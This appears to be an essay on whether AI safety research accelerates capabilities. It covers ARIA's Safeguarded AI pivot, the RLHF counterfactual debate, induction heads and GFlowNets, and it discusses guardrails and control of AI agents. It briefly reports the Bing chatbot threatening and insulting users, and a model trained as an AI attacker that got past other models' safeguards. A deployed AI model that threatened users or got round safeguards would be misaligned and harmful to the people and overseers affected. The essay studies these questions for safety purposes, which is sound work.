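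In 2022 Yann LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed an agent with separate modules for predicting, scoring and acting. The predictor would work with codes instead of pixels. Schmidhuber soon objected that he had published the main ideas between 1990 and 2015. LeCun had already written in the paper that he did not claim to be first with its individual ideas, and that its contribution was to fit them together.

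In 2020, Max Schwarzer and colleagues, most of them in Montreal, published a method much like that of Meta's V-JEPA 2, including the slowly updated copy of the encoder. They used it to help agents learn Atari games from little experience. Five years later, Meta applied similar methods to robots, using far more video. So the method would probably have existed without LeCun. It is less clear that Meta would have spent years on latent prediction without him, while much of the industry was learning to generate pictures.

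### Which safety ideas is anyone else looking for?

The evidence supports distinguishing results that many groups are racing towards from results that nobody else is seeking. In a race, removing the leader typically delays the result by weeks or months. If nobody else is seeking the result, the delay could be years, and whoever eventually works on the problem may solve it differently. If a group has a 2% chance of finding an idea first, and would find it four months before anyone else, its work brings the idea forward by about two and a half days on average. With a three-year lead, the average is about 22 days.

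The table sorts the safety work by this distinction. The last column is a judgement, since nobody outside the companies can see everything they are trying.

| What safety researchers want | Who else wants it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate learned simulators | Nearly every company in robotics and world models | Race |
| Predictions that stay accurate when a planner searches for mistakes | Anyone who trains agents inside a model | Mostly a race |
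| AI that writes and checks proofs | AI companies and mathematicians | Race |
| Truthful, well-calibrated answers in words | AI companies, whose customers dislike false answers | Race for the result, but not for LawZero's way of getting it |
| Formal models of real settings, with agreed limits on harm | Engineers in aviation and similar fields, for narrow systems | Mostly unsought for general AI agents |
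| Training that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers | Hardly anyone | Unsought |
| Proofs that capable agents contain a world model | A few theorists | Mostly unsought |

The history of the last row supports its place in the table. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem used a very weak notion of a model. Richens and Everitt published their much stronger result 54 years later. Companies had little reason to look for Richens and Everitt's result because they could build capable agents without it.

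If these judgements are right, the parts of the work that would most help someone build an agent are mostly in the crowded rows, while the parts that matter mainly for safety are mostly in the others. A defender of the research needs this pattern, because it means the harm is more likely than the benefit to have happened without the research.

LawZero's predictor is the most important possible exception. Companies don't seem to be seeking its training method today, but Bengio thinks the resulting system might be more capable than current ones. If he's right, LawZero's work could give agent builders a method they would otherwise have found years later. Safety researchers might likewise underestimate industry's interest in other techniques, since companies may want a technique only after seeing it work, as they did with training on human feedback.

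The benefit is also less certain in the rows for results that companies aren't looking for. When many companies are looking for a result, they are ready to use it once someone finds it. A safety group could develop consequence-invariant training several years before anyone else and still have no effect on the agents that companies deploy, because the companies weren't looking for it and may not adopt it.

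## What happened when industry progress overtook a safety programme?

In 2025 ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, was about to spend £18 million on machine learning for the programme. AI companies seemed likely to produce much of the same thing anyway, so ARIA cancelled the work and moved the money to a part of the programme where it expected to achieve more.

### What the £18 million was for

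Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, the proof-checking guardrail in ARIA's original plan. In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA set this area four objectives. For an electricity grid, one of the applications ARIA had in mind, they would look roughly like this:

- **World-modelling:** help engineers write a formal model of how the grid behaves.
- **Coherent reasoning:** draw correct conclusions from the model when exact calculation would take too long.
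- **Safety verification:** check that a proposed action keeps the chance of a blackout below a limit.
- **Policy training:** train a controller that runs the grid well, with a more cautious backup that takes over if the check fails.

ARIA wanted the team to fine-tune copies of companies' existing frontier models rather than train a model from scratch. Every improvement in those models would therefore have helped the team but also left it less to do.

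ARIA planned to give all £18 million, 31% of the programme's £59 million, to one British non-profit to spend in 2026 and 2027. The winner also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources. Applicants could use up to 10 pages for their technical plan and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, such as how it would select and replace board members.

ARIA cared so much about the organisation because the work was dual use. ARIA wrote in its original 2024 programme thesis that success would reduce accidents but also make AI substantially easier to misuse. An AI system that can train a controller to meet any specification can also train one to meet a harmful specification. ARIA therefore wanted the team to work in a secure environment under strict non-disclosure agreements, and to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets.

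Before committing the £18 million, ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund none of the proposals. Each team had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on the four objectives and predict how the results would change over two years, given both its own work and general progress in AI. This is close to asking each team to estimate its counterfactual impact.

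### The decision to stop

David Dalrymple, who designed the programme and was then its director, explained the cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every new frontier model over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed "to come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

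Dalrymple also pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. These had also exceeded expectations, and he was relying on a trend across four or five models. The trend is reasonable evidence, because a model that can finish longer software tasks will probably need less special training to write proofs. But it doesn't show directly whether the model can turn a grid engineer's knowledge into equations that the engineer would approve.

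When Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. This probably happened around the application deadline of 1 October, since Dalrymple recalled in an interview ARIA published on 28 November that applications were close to closing. Because ARIA had split the funding into stages, it lost at most the £1 million for writing proposals, and applicants lost the time they had spent applying.

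The £18 million went to the mathematical toolkit, which people and AI systems would use to write formal models and check proofs about them. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), the agency had offered £14.2 million for the toolkit's software platform and user interfaces. If all £18 million went to the platform and interfaces, their funding would more than double, to £32.2 million.

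Frontier models had become a substitute for the machine-learning team, but Dalrymple expected AI progress to make the toolkit more useful. If AI systems can write ten times as many proofs, engineers have more need for software that checks and stores them.

ARIA's decision shows that it expected an extra pound to achieve more if spent on the toolkit than on machine learning, but someone else might still build such a toolkit. Dalrymple said that AI companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, which gives them a reason to build their own proof tools.

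### Was the forecast right?

Dalrymple's forecast looks accurate for proofs about software. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, describes how much work these proofs used to take in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

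Ammann's other example is zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. Developers of the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite zlib in Lean. They also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. The cancelled team would have tried to produce this kind of ability by fine-tuning.

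The evidence on world-modelling is weaker. Ammann warns that a proof is only as strong as the specification and assumptions behind it, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". One team in the programme, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. An AI model could write many of the equations, but somebody still has to find out what happens when a shipment arrives late and whom the delay harms.

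Controllers made of neural networks are also a harder case than zlib. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA says it may be impractical to find an exact formula proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It hopes to use certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the grid's frequency is off by x, and the controller halves the error every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every second, and checking that is enough to prove that the error shrinks toward zero. Nobody could write the equivalent function by hand for a real grid, so an AI system would train a network to serve as one, and a small trusted program would check it.

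The toolkit is meant to support this search for certificates. Part of the cancelled team's planned work has therefore moved to another part of the programme, which suggests that ARIA didn't expect companies to deliver all of it.

### Why an agreement on gatekeepers mattered

In May 2026 ARIA gave a second reason for changing course: timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

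The original plan depended heavily on such an agreement. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA hoped to persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with mathematical safety guarantees, until they had built good enough defences against rogue AI. It used a simple game-theory model to work out when they would accept this. The restrictions would have to last less than 15 years, and the restricted systems would have to earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Under these and some other conditions, no participant would gain by breaking the agreement alone.

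ARIA also dropped the next round of projects applying gatekeepers to physical systems such as energy networks. It had wanted to show that companies could offer narrow AI with guarantees instead of a general chatbot. ARIA said that this plan assumed high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available, and that progress since then had proved this false.

Neither change means somebody else had built the gatekeeper. The safety group's guardrail becomes redundant if a company builds the same one first, but if governments don't require guardrails and companies don't want them, the guardrail is less useful whoever builds it. Calling both situations "being overtaken by industry" would make this case look like stronger evidence for replaceability than it is.

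### From power grids to secure software

The programme now has two parts, building the toolkit and applying it. The toolkit work covers mathematical theory, software, ways for people to check what AI agents produce, and the question of who decides which risks are acceptable. The applications start with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

One reason to start there is that proofs have already worked. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break. The need has also grown, because AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. Ammann argues that finding and patching flaws one at a time helps attackers about as much as defenders, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws.

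ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of cybersecurity work and has since awarded £22 million to eight projects. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA has reopened the call and now reviews applications every quarter, but expects to fund only a few more projects.

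This is quite different from the world models the programme set out to build. A proof about zlib requires an exact description of a programming language, but no prediction of what a bystander will do. The £59 million budget therefore overstates safety spending on world models even more than before.

ARIA is still pursuing the broader aim. Its theory teams are trying to develop a common language for many kinds of model, from differential equations to descriptions of chance events. The active projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include one at Bristol called "Event Structures as World Models" and one at Oxford on certifying how AI agents behave in the world. ARIA also wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But for now, most of the new money for applications is going to software security, which many companies and governments also want.

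### The case for carrying on

*Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post from February 2024, supported the original plan as the most credible alternative to scaled transformers, which it described as too flawed to be a credible path to safety. Someone who holds that view has a reason to object to the cancellation, because better transformers don't remove the need for an alternative to them. But the original plan also relied on frontier models, which would have worked in a sealed environment while other software checked their results.

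A stronger objection is that companies' models might be capable enough for the job but not trustworthy enough. Dalrymple answers that people don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof if they can trust the small program that checks it. This works well for the proof, but less well if an AI also helps write the specification and leaves out a way somebody could get hurt, because the proof will then be valid and the system still dangerous. ARIA accepts part of this point. One of its open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

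The cancellation also meant that ARIA didn't create the non-profit. Frontier models may supply the abilities its staff would have developed, but not a board whose only mission is to serve the public. However, the non-profit couldn't have stopped companies from selling similar abilities, so its secrecy would have protected the public less than ARIA hoped in 2024.

### How much the decision proves

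Researchers seldom say that others will soon make their work unnecessary, so Dalrymple's judgement about a programme he designed carries more weight than the same claim from a critic. But he didn't have to give up any money, because ARIA spent the £18 million on another part of the same programme. His judgement would have been stronger evidence if the money had gone back to the Treasury.

Nobody can know what would have happened if the team had got its grant. It's also unclear how much the quality of the applicants affected Dalrymple's expectation that ARIA would choose none of them. He attributed the expectation to AI progress, but the conditions were demanding, and in 2024 ARIA had already wondered whether it could attract strong enough participants to Britain. The proposals could help settle this, because ARIA had asked applicants to forecast general AI progress on each objective. Comparing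 those forecasts with what models can do now would test Dalrymple's judgement much better than the examples ARIA has published.

Even if companies would probably have done the work anyway, funding it could have brought the result forward considerably on average. Suppose the team would have finished at the end of 2027. Suppose there was a 70% chance that companies would have the same capabilities by then, a 20% chance that they would take a year longer, and a 10% chance that they would take three years longer. The expected time shift is

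0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 years.

In this invented example, all six months of expected benefit come from the 30% of cases in which the optimistic forecast is wrong. So ARIA needed to believe both that companies would probably catch up and that the toolkit was a better use of the money. Dalrymple made that comparison but didn't publish an estimate of the benefits of either option.

The companies that overtook the programme were building general frontier models rather than scene simulators. Dalrymple's explanation mentions frontier models but not systems like Genie or Cosmos. A safety team that adapts companies' language models is unusually easy for those companies to replace, because each new model may already do what the team was adding.

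LawZero is less exposed to this kind of replacement. Yoshua Bengio, who was also Safeguarded AI's scientific director in 2025, wants to train LawZero's predictor in a different way, and more capable language models don't provide that method. The objectives for Technical Area 2 allowed a related approach, in which networks learn to approximate the probabilities implied by a world model. But ARIA cancelled the whole area and published no separate judgement on that approach.

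ARIA was judging how useful the work would be, and it didn't withdraw its 2024 warning about misuse. If Dalrymple was right about the companies, the team would probably have hastened dangerous uses very little, for the same reason it would have added little to safety. But in the 30% of cases where companies fell behind, the team would have had the new capabilities a year or more before anyone else, and a leak would have done the most harm in those cases.

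## Has safety-motivated research sped up capabilities before?

Nobody has shown that a safety group's world model sped up the development of capable agents, and most of these models are too new to tell. Older techniques offer better evidence. The most debated is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made practical and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. People who know the history well still disagree about whether RLHF brought powerful AI forward by days or by months.

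### Training an AI on people's choices

RLHF replaces a hand-written score with people's judgements. In the version that Christiano and colleagues (2017) published in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give each clip a score R that predicts the choice:

probability of picking clip 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

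If the clips score 3 and 2, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will pick the first one. The agent then trains to earn high scores. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

The 2017 paper cites several other researchers who had already trained agents on people's preferences. But Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalls that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to prove them wrong and then move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check alone.

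The method also works on text, with people comparing answers instead of clips. OpenAI tried this in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team started by Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, finished a first language-model project in 2019. In early 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way.

Without further training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it gets. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a Llama model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A chatbot just answers the question. Developers can also teach a model to do this by having it imitate good answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning.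 Much of the dispute about RLHF is over how well imitation could have replaced it.

### Could OpenAI have built ChatGPT without it?

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well, and that a ChatGPT trained on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had gotten. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and he expected companies to develop RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially.

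Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over what a chatbot would refuse to say. He also said that no capabilities-focused company had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the years after GPT-3. Anthropic had one, but many of the same people had built it.

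Several comparisons bear on this:

- **Two OpenAI models.** OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano saw a real but modest improvement. However, the models may also have had different pretraining data, and text-davinci-002 already used human ratings.
- **InstructGPT.** OpenAI's raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, treats this as strong evidence for Habryka's side. Ngo describes the larger model as fine-tuned on demonstrations, but OpenAI's headline comparison seems to have been with plain GPT-3. If so, the result combines the effects of imitation and RLHF. In the comments, Ngo also accepted that the small model may have learned the tastes of its particular raters, which could bring the factor of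 100 "a long way down".
- **Bing's chatbot.** In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened and insulted some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka saw it as an example of the next-best technique failing commercially. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.
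- **A thousand examples.** In May 2023 researchers at Meta fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. This supports Christiano, although the researchers could choose their examples knowing what a successful chatbot looked like.

Most of these comparisons measure the quality of ordinary answers, but Habryka's argument depends more on how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something terrible. A better test would train two chatbots from the same base model with the same budget for human labour, one by imitation and one with RLHF, and let the public attack both. If the imitation-trained chatbot withstood the attacks, Christiano would be right that OpenAI had a substitute for RLHF. No test of this kind seems to have been published at the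 time.

OpenAI could probably have released a popular chatbot without RLHF, but the release would have been riskier and might have come somewhat later.

### Days, weeks or years

Habryka valued ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a total that he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano first objected to the figure, thinking it referred to a narrower kind of investment. Once they had agreed on what they were counting, their estimates were closer than the tone of the argument suggested:

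| Who | What they assessed | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least 4–8 weeks. His estimate is higher partly because he thinks the new money went more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does. He also worried that ChatGPT had pushed Google and Microsoft into a race, so that more companies were now trying to build powerful AI, an effect that a time shift doesn't measure.

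Both estimates are guesses, as Christiano and Habryka say themselves. Christiano's estimate of a few days is about what the effort model would predict for a small group. Habryka's figure requires RLHF to have been more like a rare idea whose absence was delaying a product.

Researchers also disagree about how the speed-up affected later progress. Christiano argued that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught on. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this kind of argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. A commenter on Ngo's post defends a narrower version of the argument, that if a capability arrives sooner, the world has fewer chips at that point, so the next steps take longer. This is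 plausible, but the argument is weaker if the early arrival also persuades investors to pay for more chips, as ChatGPT did.

### Who would have done it instead?

Christiano's argument depends on other people being ready to develop RLHF, and in 2022 some were. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out. A commenter on Ngo's post cites an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as evidence that Anthropic had a chatbot it chose not to release. So if OpenAI had dropped out, the delay might have been only months.

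Ngo answers that the people behind these alternatives were also motivated by safety, at least nominally. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led the work on Sparrow. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. At OpenAI, several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the internet. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

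This affects how much difference the safety researchers made. Suppose four safety-minded teams are within a few months of the same method, and nobody else would develop it for another three years. Removing one team delays the method by a few months at most, but removing all four delays it by three years. Christiano can therefore be right about his own impact, and Ngo can also be right that safety researchers as a group had a much larger one.

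The three-year figure is only an illustration, and the true gap was probably shorter. Google had built LaMDA, a capable chatbot trained without RLHF, by early 2022. Character.AI, founded by people who had worked on LaMDA, was attracting users that autumn. One commenter on Ngo's post estimates the safety community's total effect on AI progress at two to four years at most, but the estimate covers everything the community did, and the commenter shows no calculation for it.

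RLHF may not be the largest part of that total. Christiano thinks there is a stronger case that safety-motivated people did harm by helping to train language models. Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, using 10,000 chips, and argued for it partly on the grounds that useful safety research needed stronger models. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Ngo says that DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said of Sparrow that he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

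It's hard to say how much of this counts as safety-motivated research. Ngo doubts that some of the safety arguments were sincere, and he understands that Amodei also wanted to stay ahead of China. The Transformer came from Google researchers with no particular interest in AI safety, and Christiano points out that OpenAI's first work on pretraining language models was also unconnected to safety. Safety-minded researchers probably sped up the scaling of language models, but they built on ideas that others already had.

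Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with Ngo that many of these examples of commercial acceleration seemed right. But he doesn't think they settle whether the work was worth doing, because Ngo hasn't weighed them carefully against the benefits. Marks expects almost any progress on alignment to make AI more commercially useful, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026) warns that safety researchers may now be repeating the mistake by building AI systems to automate alignment research, because those systems could probably automate capabilities research too.

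### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, often in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a story and the latest word is "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. The team argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

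Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding to design a rival to the Transformer (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). A Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, which takes much less work for long texts, but they were worse at language. Fu and colleagues suspected that these models couldn't do what induction heads do, and tested this with two artificial tasks. In one, a special symbol appears early in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to recall what followed it the first time. A Transformer-style network with two layers scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%.

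Their new design, H3, adds what was missing. One component remembers the last few words, another stores a word for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by other signals lets the network compare words. H3 also scored 100%. On ordinary web text, it closed most of the gap with Transformers:

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 |
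| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares words. In the table, the interpretability finding clearly helps models without attention. The older design had failed the test based on induction heads on its own, but with two attention layers added, it did almost as well as H3. So the finding contributed little to the best model in the comparison. Fu and colleagues also drew on other sources, including earlier work on forms of attention that need less compute and a second memory test that was older than Anthropic's paper.

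An overlapping team published Hyena, which replaces attention with long filters that mix information from across the text, in February 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, signed a public call to pause large AI experiments the following month. By December, *Zoology* (2023) had found that designs like Hyena still trailed attention, and attributed 82% of the gap to their weaker recall of things mentioned earlier in the text.

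Later models build on H3 and Hyena, though neither replaced the Transformer. Mamba, which Tri Dao co-wrote a year after H3, reuses part of H3's design, and Nvidia has released language models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Biologists have used versions of Hyena to model DNA. The leading AI companies haven't said that their best models use any of these designs. Anthropic's finding therefore seems to have helped researchers develop ways to process long texts with less compute, with little visible effect on when powerful AI arrives.

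### GFlowNets went the other way

Bengio's group introduced GFlowNets in 2021 as a way to propose many different promising molecules, for example in the search for drugs, and safety wasn't the stated purpose. Bengio later made similar sampling methods part of his safety plans, which is why GFlowNets are sometimes mentioned as a safety technique that ended up advancing capabilities. But safety researchers adopted a general technique, which other people then developed further for their own reasons.

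Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to find the answer with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet is trained to produce each answer with a probability that depends on its reward. Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, each with reward 2, and a wrong one with reward 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the model to give only one of the correct solutions. If a GFlowNet's probabilities are proportional to e^reward, it gives each correct solution 47% of the time and the wrong one 6%, ignoring the probabilities the model assigned before training. Variety helps when a problem has several routes to an answer and the most obvious one sometimes fails.

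*FlowRL* (2025) applied this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Turning rewards into probabilities requires dividing each one by the total over all possible answers, and FlowRL trained a small extra network to estimate that total for each problem.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the extra network did not help. When they replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network also made training unstable, with enormous updates in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL, developed at Microsoft, instead estimates the total from the batch of answers that training already generates. It worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters, including some on which FlowRL failed completely. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on programming contests, 112 points above a comparable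 model trained to maximise reward. An AI attacker trained with GFlowRL also broke through other models' safeguards more often than the previous best attacker.

A company took up the technique five years after its invention. But Liu and colleagues say that the dominant methods still maximise reward, and no leading AI company has announced that it trains its main models this way. So far, the exchange may have helped safety more than harmed it. Microsoft has just worked out how to make one of these sampling methods stable at a large scale, which would help LawZero at no cost if its predictor uses similar methods.

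### When the timing changed

RLHF probably affected when an important product was released, while induction heads and GFlowNets seem to have had much less effect. Four differences might explain this. They can suggest where to look, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

| Condition | RLHF, 2017–2022 | Induction heads in H3 | GFlowNets in reasoning models | Safety-motivated world models, 2026 |
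|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work came early | Yes, five years before ChatGPT | No, Transformers were well established | No, other training methods were well established | No for simulators, yes for LawZero's training method |
| Few others were trying | Yes, outside safety teams | No, many groups wanted cheaper designs | Yes | No for simulators, yes for LawZero's method |
| The researchers had large models | Yes | No, at most 2.7 billion parameters | Only once Microsoft took it up | Partly |
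| It solved a problem that blocked a product | Probably | No | Not so far | Possibly |

Whether the first two conditions hold depends on the kind of world model. A safety group that improved a robot simulator today would be joining a crowded field late, unlike OpenAI in 2017. Most companies see no need for LawZero's consequence-invariant training, which makes it more like RLHF before RLHF worked.

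LawZero differs most from the RLHF researchers in its access to large models. The RLHF researchers worked at OpenAI, which owned GPT-3, so they could test an idea on the model and hand the result to a product team. The 2017 attempt failed, and the same basic idea worked on language only after the models had improved, which suggests that this access mattered a lot. LawZero probably has far less computing power, even with Nvidia's donation. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind have better access to large models, but their best-known work on world models consists of theorems, which don't require large models.

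The last condition deserves the most attention. Companies can make a robot simulator look better without LawZero, but they need customers to trust AI agents with money, medical records and machinery. One commenter on Ngo's post argued that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it, and then can't earn the money to build the next one. A guardrail that reliably stopped harmful actions could remove that obstacle for agents, as RLHF helped to do for chatbots. It would have this commercial effect by working as intended, even if nobody turned the predictor into an agent. For example, a bank that had refused to let an AI agent make payments might allow it, and the agent's developer could spend the extra revenue on building a more capable one.

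## Can safety researchers change which designs industry pursues?

RLHF changed how companies train chatbots, regardless of how it affected ChatGPT's release date. A small safety group may likewise be able to influence the design of world models, even if its work makes better ones arrive only a few days sooner. Its chances are best while companies are still choosing between designs, and on problems they have little reason to solve themselves.

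### Putting protection first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, by trying to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. This strategy is now usually called differential technology development.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A guardrail is a safety technology because it makes an existing agent less dangerous. Verified software, which Safeguarded AI now funds, is defensive because it limits what an attacker's agent can break into. LawZero's Scientist AI could be a substitute, as wind power can be for coal, if it answered researchers' questions so well that they didn't need an agent.

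The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach may still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. The 2024 journal version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renames the approach and also considers halting dangerous technologies altogether.

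On this view, how much time separates the arrival of the guardrail from that of the dangerous agent matters more than either date. In the earlier calculation, LawZero and Safeguarded AI brought general-purpose agents forward by about half a day and a usable guardrail forward by seven weeks to eleven months. If those figures are roughly right, the guardrail gains nearly all of that time relative to the agents. But an early guardrail is of little use if companies have by then settled on agents that it can't be attached to.

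### How two early adopters can decide a contest

In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur published a model of how an industry can settle on one technology because of a few early choices. Suppose robot makers choose between two designs one at a time, in random order. Design A has a separate predictor that an inspector can query, while design B uses a single network for both prediction and control. Half the companies prefer A and half prefer B.

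Suppose each company gains 3.5 points if it picks the design it prefers. It also gains 1 point for every earlier company that picked the same design, because those companies have made tools, collected data and trained engineers for it. At first, every company picks the design it prefers. Once one design is 4 companies ahead, its 4-point advantage outweighs the 3.5 points for preference and every later company picks it, an outcome economists call lock-in.

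Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. If A is k companies ahead, its chance of winning the whole market is

(k + 4) / 8.

When neither design leads, A has a 50% chance. If a safety group gets the first two companies to choose A, A's chance rises to 75%. In the worst case, both companies prefer B, and the group has to compensate them with a total of 6 points. The first company needs 3.5 points, and the second needs 2.5 because it already benefits from the first one's choice.

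This takes many more points if the group waits. If B is 10 companies ahead, converting two companies changes nothing. The group would have to convert seven in a row, which would take at least 24.5 points, and A would still have only one chance in eight.

The early adopters don't make robots arrive any sooner, so a group can greatly affect the design without affecting the date. The better design doesn't necessarily win, either. Robin Cowan, another economist, made a similar argument about nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and manufacturers' experience building them helped that design dominate civilian power stations.

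### Does AI lock in?

Arthur's result depends on each adoption making the design more attractive to the next company. Stanford HAI describes something like this for robots. Since the training data has to come from working machines, each robot a company deploys adds to its advantage. Early deployment can also influence standards, which makes a system harder to displace.

But software is easier to replace than a reactor. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile system used neural networks for speech recognition within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement. They replaced older methods that had decades of tools and expertise behind them.

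In the robot example, a design worth 20 points more to everybody would overcome a lead of 10 points. Early adopters therefore matter most when the designs are about equally good. A safer design that also works much better doesn't need their help, and one that works much worse will probably lose even with it.

The model also assumes many small adopters who don't plan ahead. A few large companies build the leading AI systems, and they can test several designs, combine them or wait to see what works. A safety group might need to persuade only one of them, but that company would be harder to win over with a small subsidy.

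Industry seems more likely to get locked into a way of connecting the predictor to the agent than into a particular predictor or agent. Stanford HAI reports that in some recent models, a single network learns to generate scenes, predict changes and control a robot. An overseer may then have no separate predictor to query. A guardrail could still check each command to the robot's motors, but there may be little time to stop the command, and an overseer can learn little about the plan from a single command. If factories instead required robots to submit their plans before acting, they could keep that requirement for decades and replace the guardrail whenever a better one became available.

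### Problems that companies leave half solved

A predictor is calibrated if the events to which it gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time. Engineers can check this in familiar situations by counting outcomes, but a guardrail also has to judge situations for which there are no counts. Zou writes that today's world models often leave out the uncertainty bounds, operating assumptions and causal links that a safety engineer needs. For example, a model may have learned that crashes are more common in fog but be unable to calculate how much the risk rises when fog reduces a particular sensor's range. Zou proposes "structural causal world models" to represent these causal links explicitly.

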